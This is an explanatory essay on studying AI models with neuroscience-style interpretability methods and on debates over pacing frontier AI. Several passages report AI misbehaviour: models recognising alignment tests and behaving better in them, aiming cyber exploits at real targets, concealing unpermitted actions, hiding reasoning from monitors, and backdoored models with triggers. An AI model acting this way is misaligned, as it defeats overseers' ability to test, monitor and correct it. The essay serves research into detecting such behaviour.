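# Frontier AI models as experimental subjects: neuroscience-style interpretability while models remain controllable

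## How a trained network can be studied like a brain

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network and how that produces its behaviour. Much of the field resembles neuroscience. Researchers take a trained network, record its internal activity, silence or stimulate parts of it, and observe how its output changes. They study networks ranging from small image classifiers to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In both brains and large networks, billions of simple parts together produce language or vision, and nobody wrote down how. But the two differ enormously in how much access experimenters have.

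### From text to activations

A language model works on numbers, so it first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a numeric identifier. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token.

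These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Most language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text: the vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sporting sense, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that came in, so the vector after layer ℓ is

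h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing an input, so they change with every input. Weights are the numbers that determine how one set of activations turns into the next, and they stay fixed after training ends. A neuron is a single computing unit that multiplies the incoming activations by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero.

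During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage from a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more likely. Further rounds reward the kinds of answer that people prefer. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the objective, but they don't decide what a given neuron should respond to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Keller and Eisenmann point out that people understand the hardware well, the matrix multiplications are explicit and the training objective is known, yet nobody can predict from these what a model will be able to do. Researchers lack a description of the procedure that the weights carry out.

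### Five operations

As a toy example, suppose the activation has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and a single downstream neuron multiplies them by the weights 2 and −1, adds the products, and outputs the sum or zero, whichever is larger. On this input it outputs 2·3 − 1·4 = 2. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

Recording means saving h while the model runs. In the toy example, this gives the exact values, 3 and 4. A neuroscientist recording from a living brain uses electrodes, which reach few neurons, or functional MRI. A typical functional MRI measuring unit covers 27 cubic millimetres and, as Keller and Eisenmann note, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

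Decoding asks whether one can read some property of the input off the recorded activations. The usual instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier of the form

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w·h is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add), b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the probe computes 3 − 2 = 1, and p is about 0.73. Training the probe means finding the w and b that give high values of p on examples that have the property and low values on the rest; the model's own weights do not change. Neuroscientists use essentially the same method on brain scans and call it multi-voxel pattern analysis. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, as it processed true and false statements. The probe distinguished the true statements from the false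 ones with 94% accuracy, using the activations of layer 12 and some preprocessing.

Ablation removes or silences something to see what fails, as a lesion does in a brain. To ablate a direction v of length 1, the experimenter computes

h' = h − (h·v)v.

The dot product h·v measures how far the activation extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much. With v = (1, 0), h·v is 3 and h' is (0, 4). The downstream neuron now receives −4 and outputs 0 instead of 2. Ablating this direction is the same as silencing the first unit. With a slanted direction such as v = (0.8, 0.6), h·v is 4.8 and h' is (−0.84, 1.12), so both numbers change. Slanted directions matter because a feature, a pattern of activation that stands for one recognisable concept, often spreads over many neurons. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting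 them overlap.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, 2026) directly compares disturbed language models with damaged human brains. The study used data from 410 people with chronic aphasia, a language impairment, after a stroke to fit models that predict the site of brain damage from a patient's errors on clinical tests. It then disturbed the layers of language models, gave the language models the same tests, and mapped their errors onto the human brain.

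Steering adds something instead of taking it away:

h' = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. With v = (1, 0) and α = 2 the activation becomes (5, 4) and the downstream neuron outputs 6. With α = −3 it becomes (0, 4), the same as after ablation, but only by coincidence. On another input with h = (1, 4), ablation again gives (0, 4) while steering by −3 gives (−2, 4). Ablation takes out whatever is there, and steering adds a fixed amount regardless.

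A common way to find a direction v for some behaviour is to average the activations over prompts that produce it, then subtract the average over matched prompts that do not. Researchers have used this method to find directions for a model's tendency to refuse requests. Pushing activations along such a direction is the counterpart of electrical stimulation in neuroscience, or of optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off. Barez and colleagues warn that a push along one direction can affect several features at once, and that a direction found on one model or task may not work on another. A change in behaviour shows that the direction influences the model but does not explain the mechanism.

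Tracing connections means finding which components feed into which, and how strongly. In the toy case, the first number contributes +6 to the downstream neuron and the second contributes −4. A set of connected components that carries out one computation is called a circuit. Neuroscientists similarly map how neurons connect, and call the map a connectome. But *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that a map of all the neurons and connections in the tiny worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how it behaves.

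Researchers also test suspected pathways by activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy some of the activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's. Copying the first number of (1, 4) into (3, 4) cuts the toy neuron's output from 2 to 0, so the difference between the two inputs affects the output through the first number.

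### What makes a network easier to study than a brain

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah lists six advantages that interpretability has over brain research and urges colleagues to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible".

First, an experimenter can record the response of every neuron to millions of stimuli, without noise or fatigue, and can record from the same neurons again later. Second, the experimenter can inspect the weights directly. A finished connectome would show which neurons connect, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. In the toy network, the weights 2 and −1 give both the direction and the strength of each effect.

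The third advantage Olah lists is repetition. Image networks often apply the same weights at every location in a picture, so thousands of units are copies of one another. By Olah's count, the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early visual layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, have about 1,000 distinct ones. Researchers can study that many one by one.

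The fourth concerns stimuli. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might be detecting a whole head, an ear, a patch of fur, or something that often appears with dogs. Researchers can start from random noise and adjust the image step by step so that the neuron fires more. The resulting image shows whether the neuron responds to, for example, a complete dog head or mainly to eyes. As Olah acknowledges, the constraints researchers place on the optimisation also shape the image.

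Exact intervention is the fifth advantage. Olah cites experimenters who removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and others who blinded a game-playing agent to one particular enemy and left its other skills intact. The sixth is that every laboratory can work on an identical subject. Animals die, and electrodes have to come out. By contrast, anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can look up the neuron labelled 4c:447 and find the same car detector. (Olah was also glad to be spared the ethics of animal experiments, while allowing that networks might one day deserve moral consideration themselves.)

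Olah drew most of these examples from image networks, and not everything carries over to language models. Researchers can still record activity, inspect the weights and intervene. Repetition helps less. A transformer applies the same MLP at every position in the text, so each neuron needs studying only once, but a large model still has far more distinct neurons than anyone could study by hand. Optimising a stimulus from noise is also awkward, because text consists of discrete tokens that cannot be adjusted in small continuous steps as pixels can. The subject is identical for every laboratory only if its developer publishes the weights.

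The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that access to artificial networks far exceeds what is possible even in *C. elegans*. Neuroscientists often attribute what they cannot explain to a brain region they did not record or a chemical signal they did not measure, but researchers studying an artificial network cannot do the same. If they still find no satisfying explanation, she argues, then neuroscience has lacked adequate tools of analysis as well as data.

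### A controllable subject

A model is controllable, as the term is used here, if researchers can stop, copy, reset and alter it, and if it does not undermine their study of it. Anyone who holds the weights already has most of this control, because the model is a file. Restoring the weights and clearing the conversation removes any memory of the previous trial, which a human volunteer would keep, so an experimenter can repeat a trial a thousand times and change one detail each time.

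Copying also allows experiments on development that no one could run on a person. Barez and colleagues describe forked runs, in which researchers save a model partway through training, start several continuations from that saved state, vary a single factor and compare the results. Work of this general design has shown that poor data can leave permanent deficits if it comes early in training, but not if it comes later. Neuroscientists know this pattern from critical periods in young animals.

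A model can undermine its own study through its behaviour, even when researchers have its weights. If it acted differently whenever it recognised a test, experiments would accurately record how it behaves in tests, rather than the behaviour researchers wanted to study.

### Information that is present and information that the network uses

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. If the downstream neuron in the toy network had weights (0, 1) instead of (2, −1), the probe on the first number would work exactly as before and still give 0.73. But ablating that number, which turns (3, 4) into (0, 4), would change nothing, because the neuron would output 4 either way.

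Neuroscientists were the first to debate what decoding can show. He and colleagues list several ways a decoder can mislead. It may pick up something that merely correlates with the property of interest, and a complex enough decoder may carry out a computation that the system itself never performs. They quote the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation."

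In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model from Google, uses the information that probes can detect in it. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, removed the direction it had found, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label, but erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech, which a probe detected with 90% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy.

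The two results are harder to compare than those figures suggest, because Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions to erase phrase beginnings but 585 to erase parts of speech. Deleting 585 random directions was enough to lower accuracy to 56%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the part-of-speech experiment, but not the phrase-boundary one, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With the original erasure method, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones. With two more precise methods, which removed only 45 directions, word prediction accuracy fell to 65% and 71%, while random deletions of the same size left it at about 94%. So BERT does use parts of speech, but erasing them does much less damage than the first numbers implied.

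That null result also needs care because Elazar and colleagues erased the information just before the final prediction step, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. More generally, Barez and colleagues stress that an ablation with no effect does not prove that the network doesn't use the information, because the network may hold a second copy. For example, if a neuron outputs the larger of two identical numbers, silencing either one alone changes nothing.

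*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's answer. The study trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe on the image patch containing one shape could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying a shape's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The study used one small model, an artificial task and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that both mismatches can occur but not how often they do.

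There is some evidence from larger language models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a truth probe by Bürger and colleagues to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, while it was instructed to answer falsely. They split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for that purpose, and removed different groups of features. Removing features that both aligned with the probe and strongly affected the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of its true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equal numbers of features that only aligned with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the first group flipped 12% and the probe-only group 8.5%, so the first group still had a larger effect, but the probe-only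 features also had some. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba. A probe often recovers which broader category a term belongs to, but editing the directions it found only weakly changes the model's predictions.

For some purposes, such as raising an alarm, a probe only needs to show that information is present in the model, whether or not the model uses it to decide anything. Barez and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that other researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe using only contrasting pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time.

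## The argument for studying current models now

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked developers to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. No leading laboratory stopped, but people have continued to make versions of both requests. The two requests support each other because a delay would give researchers more time to study existing models.

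### Interpretability in a race with capability

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, made a version of the case without asking for a pause. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought nobody could stop AI progress but argued that people could change the order in which they build things. He wanted interpretability to succeed before models reach "an overwhelming level of power", and described the situation as a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

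Amodei's main reason is that tests of behaviour cannot settle whether a model deceives people, because a model that is good at deception will also do well on the test. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but isn't a test you would rely on. The same problem affects the debate about how large the danger is. Nobody had yet caught a model scheming in a truly real-world setting, so people had to judge theoretical arguments, which some found compelling and others laughable. Amodei also expected other benefits from being able to see inside models. Developers, who find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) one at a time, might be able to block them systematically. Mortgage lenders, who must by law explain their decisions, could use models that are off limits to them now.

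Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training, and scan it again, as doctors do with patients. In April 2025 that was a long way off. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of the total at best. In a more encouraging exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

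By Amodei's estimates, the most powerful AI systems might arrive three years or more before an MRI good enough to check them. He would "bet strongly" on the MRI arriving within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

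To narrow the gap, Amodei proposed that if export controls on chips kept the United States and other democracies one or two years ahead of China, they should use part of that time to put interpretability on a firmer footing before advancing AI further. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and neither would dare to slow down. Even a full two-year lead would not cover a three-year gap, but Amodei thought partial progress would still help, because each advance lets researchers find more of a model's problems. He also wanted governments to make companies disclose how they test their models. He did not want a law requiring interpretability scans, since nobody could yet say what it should require.

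Amodei asked neuroscientists in particular to join, arguing that data from artificial networks are much easier to collect. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who compiled the list of advantages over brain research, made the same request in a 2026 video keynote at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference with 1,366 attendees. The talk is not public, but a neuroscientist in the audience described it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). Olah told the audience that they had "two to three years" to make a difference to the impact of AI, though the neuroscientist could not remember whether Olah said what would happen after that. Olah argued that they should help because brains and language models both have neurons, and because anyone who cannot explain a language model, which is more accessible, probably cannot explain a brain either.

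Olah did not win over the audience. People applauded an openly antagonistic question, and some posted memes in the conference chat. The neuroscientist accepted both of Olah's reasons but thought he had misjudged his listeners. A decade ago, people who wanted to study intelligent systems and people who wanted to understand the brain could both work in neuroscience. Since then, many of those interested in intelligent systems have left for AI, which has much more money, and those who stayed mostly care about animals and brains. This is one neuroscientist's recollection, but it suggests that the people with the most relevant training may not want to study AI models.

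### Four premises

Amodei does not set his argument out step by step, but the case for intensive study now depends on four premises.

1. *Current models already show the behaviours that matter.* This fails if dangerous behaviour needs abilities that today's models lack. In 2025 Amodei conceded that most examples of deception came from experiments in which researchers had guided the training somewhat artificially. The evidence is now stronger. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that they were not allowed to take. A long-term plan to gain power would be another matter, and may need a more capable model.

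2. *Current models are still controllable.* This fails if a model can spoil the experiments, or if researchers lose access to it. It has already failed in part. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and behaved better in them, until researchers used steering to suppress the recognition. It is also becoming harder to follow a model's thinking from what it writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra.

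3. *Findings carry over to stronger models.* This fails if the next models work differently inside. Transfer was part of the plan from early on: testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 to anticipate the safety problems of "powerful future models that have not yet been built". The same post points out that outsiders cannot tell whether methods developed on open models work on the leading companies' unpublished designs. Even if a particular circuit does not reappear in the next model, the method that found it may still work there, which would be enough for some purposes.

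4. *Understanding can keep pace with capability, or someone can buy the time it needs.* This fails if capability advances too fast for interpretability and nobody is willing or able to slow it down for long enough.

A model that deceives people more skilfully is a better example of the problem, but it is also harder to study. The argument for studying current models now therefore assumes a limited period in which models misbehave in relevant ways but cannot yet thwart the people who study them. Nobody knows how long that period will last, though Olah guesses two to three years.

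### Whether a readable explanation exists

Some critics doubt that more time would help mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by reverse-engineering its neurons and circuits. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers are looking for something that probably does not exist.

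Hendrycks and Hiscott's central argument is that advanced models are too large to be captured by an explanation a person can hold in mind. A model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured what the model does, they say, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same thing. Researchers can shorten the description by keeping only the main patterns, but they then lose the unusual cases, where the risks often are. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule.

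Critics also think interpretability's record supports them. In one study of BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on a decade of interpretability work as "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to receive fewer resources.

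The size argument is strongest against the hope of explaining a model completely, but most safety questions are narrower. For example, researchers could correctly determine whether a model is lying in a given conversation even if no one can summarise the whole model. The difficulty is knowing whether their method still works in unusual cases, and the size argument still largely applies to that problem.

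Potts (2025) replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This is a reason to try, but it does not answer the objection about size, because a deterministic system can still be too complicated to summarise. Potts partly grants this, and accepts that current approaches may fail and researchers may have to find others. Some researchers have since become more hopeful. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable after all, though a network with a billion understandable parts would still be too large to summarise in a paragraph.

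Hendrycks and Hiscott support looking inside models. They favour representation engineering, which records, decodes and steers patterns of activity spread across many neurons without trying to trace every connection. They even accept Amodei's comparison with a scanner, since a real MRI shows which regions are active and does not follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They disagree with him mostly about the level at which to study a model, and their argument gives little reason to delay that study.

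### Unreliable detectors

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that full understanding "hasn't really panned out". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, summed up his view by saying that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". Models are too complex for researchers to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

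In a May 2025 post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argued that finding no signs of deception in a model does not prove that it is honest, because researchers' tools miss things. He did not think behavioural tests would be reliable either, so he wanted developers to combine several imperfect methods, with interpretability as one layer of defence.

How much a second layer of testing adds depends on whether it misses the same models as the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten and a probe misses three in ten. If their failures are independent, a dangerous model gets past both three times in a hundred. But if every model that gets past the tests also gets past the probe, the figure stays at one in ten and the probe adds nothing. There is some reason to expect the failures to be partly independent, because a model that controls its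 output does not necessarily control its activations. Researchers would have to measure the degree of independence for each model.

Potts supports the field but still regards safety as the hardest point to answer. In August 2025 he wrote that interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer, and that most gains had come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term,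 because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out the month after Potts wrote, behavioural tests stopped working, and researchers partly repaired them by changing the model's activations. This is close to the example Potts lacked, but it is still only one example.

Potts answers people who think interpretability never improves anything by listing several cases in which studying a network's internals led to a better one, the earliest being an image classifier in 2013. But if understanding a model helps engineers build a stronger one, some interpretability research also speeds up the progress in capabilities that it is supposed to catch up with in Amodei's race.

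### Two teams narrow their aims

Both of the best-known interpretability teams at AI companies have since given up complete understanding as their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on whatever most helps the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well.

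Much of the team's reasoning comes from its disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. The team had hoped that these would turn any activation into a list of readable features. It tracked progress by measuring how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct the original activations with only a few features active. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant, or how small the error had to be before one could trust the features. The team learned more when it tried to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge, though they remained useful for discovering things no one had thought to look for.

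Nanda and colleagues now tie their projects to "proxy tasks", which are objective tasks that give quick feedback. Success on one should make a researcher believe they are closer to the real goal. The team's main example is suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple steering worked better in that case than more complex methods. The team does not say that ambitious work is useless or that everyone should stop it.

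The change also has critics. One reader who replied to the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and feared that a field that demands a plan for impact will miss such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a more specific problem. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and pragmatic researchers compare them with less demanding methods that use only a model's outputs. Only work that wins this comparison survives, and it may not be the work that taught anyone how the model functions.

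Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that for years the team mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise. The shift is partly a response to demand from investigators, who want to know after an incident what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and its written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide.

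With these narrower aims, a team that examines each new model as it appears depends less on old findings carrying over and does not have to finish a complete theory before powerful AI arrives. But it has to repeat the work for every release, at the pace of the releases. Interpretability has become more useful to Anthropic, but the company's choice of goals 6 to 18 months away suggests that it no longer plans to understand the whole model in time for its 2027 target.

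### How much time a slowdown buys

By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought that steering was enough. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

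In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He instead proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic has taken two smaller steps by itself, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The company is delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next.

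The next day, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the forecasting model somewhat underestimates the delay. The delay is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the training run that starts in January can presumably use whatever the researchers have learned by then.

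The waiting periods have a larger effect because they would apply again to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives separate estimates for the arrival of superintelligence, but it uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
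|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid automation. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are not longer because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They compare their result with Amodei's hope, in the September essay, that pacing might add "even an extra year or two"; a 60-day wait adds about a third of a year.

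These numbers don't account for the chance to study a new model during the waiting period, before it helps build its successor. Two weeks is not long for that, but the order is the one Amodei asked for in 2025. How much the six-week delay helps will also depend on how many people and how much computing power Anthropic moves from building models to studying them.

Others think the approach falls far short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Amodei proposes slowing to perhaps 85, while Häggström wants to stop the car. Lifland supports the waiting periods but believes that making the risk very small will take many years, even if AI systems speed up safety research, and the US lead over China is nowhere near that long. Lifland would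 pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement. If China refused and raced ahead, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was responding to the September essay. The November essay partly meets this objection with proposals for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the training or release of models that present an unacceptable risk. For now, the 14-day wait is voluntary and covers only Anthropic.

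## Recording single neurons, from InceptionV1 to Qwen3-32B

Extra time with a model only helps if researchers have methods that work on it. The simplest method, borrowed from single-cell recording in neuroscience, is to choose a neuron, show the model many inputs, and note which ones make the neuron fire. This worked well on parts of early image networks, but other neurons gave such confusing results that much of the field stopped studying individual neurons and trained separate networks to find features instead. In late 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too soon.

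### What makes a neuron fire

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded neurons in people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. A neuron in one patient's hippocampus fired at seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all at 80 other pictures. Another patient had a neuron that fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. These cells resemble "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each stand for a single person or thing. But the experimenters could show only a few pictures, so they could not know what else would make the cells fire. The Aniston neuron later turned out to also fire at Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Many biological neurons have what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, which *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*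 (2026) compares to the mixed responses of artificial neurons.

With the car detector in InceptionV1, neuron 4c:447, an experimenter can run the network on more than a million photographs and sort them by how strongly the neuron fires. The top of the list shows cars. The next step is to build a stimulus from noise, as in Olah's example of the dog neuron. This technique, called feature visualisation, looks for the image x that maximises

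a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At each step the experimenter calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. Without any penalty the result is often a kind of patterned static that excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. Shifting and rotating the image a little between steps also helps to prevent this.

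For 4c:447, the result shows wheels below and windows above. The weights, which no one could check for the Aniston cell, show the same arrangement. Window detectors in the previous layer excite the neuron when they fire at the top of its field of view and inhibit it when they fire at the bottom, and wheel detectors do the reverse.

Other neurons in the same network were harder to explain. Neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others argued from feature visualisations that it was not detecting something cats and cars have in common. They called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Later image networks had them too. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dreyer and colleagues on ResNet50, in which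 one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

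If the features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the activation is h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. A later layer can estimate a feature's strength by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, h is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The correct values are 1, 0 and 0. The two errors of −1/2, called interference, arise because the directions are not at right angles. Neurons that replace negative values with zero remove these errors exactly.

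This stops working when several features are present together. With the first two at strength 1, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so after the threshold both features appear at half strength. With all three at strength 1, the vectors cancel and h is (0, 0). Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features are rare. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, then about 95% of the time that any feature is present, it is the only one.

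Someone recording from the second neuron would find it confusing, because its activation is positive when the second feature is present and negative when the third is, and those features could be as different as cats and cars. With more neurons, there is much more room for overlap. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03 in size, so a layer can hold many more than 1,000 features with little interference between any two.

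Elhage and colleagues trained small networks in 2022 to compress artificial features into too few neurons and then recover them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the result as showing that superposition is an efficient way to store rarely active features. The experiment shows that networks can use superposition, but not that it explains polysemantic neurons in language models. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in language models, and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent just two features, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. The layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, but each neuron responds to both because the features don't line up with the neurons.

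### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, recording from one neuron at a time will not separate them, and researchers need to find the directions first. From 2023 many of them used sparse autoencoders for this. The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text, saves the activations h from one layer, and trains a second network on them. Its encoder turns each activation into a long list of feature strengths,

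f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e),

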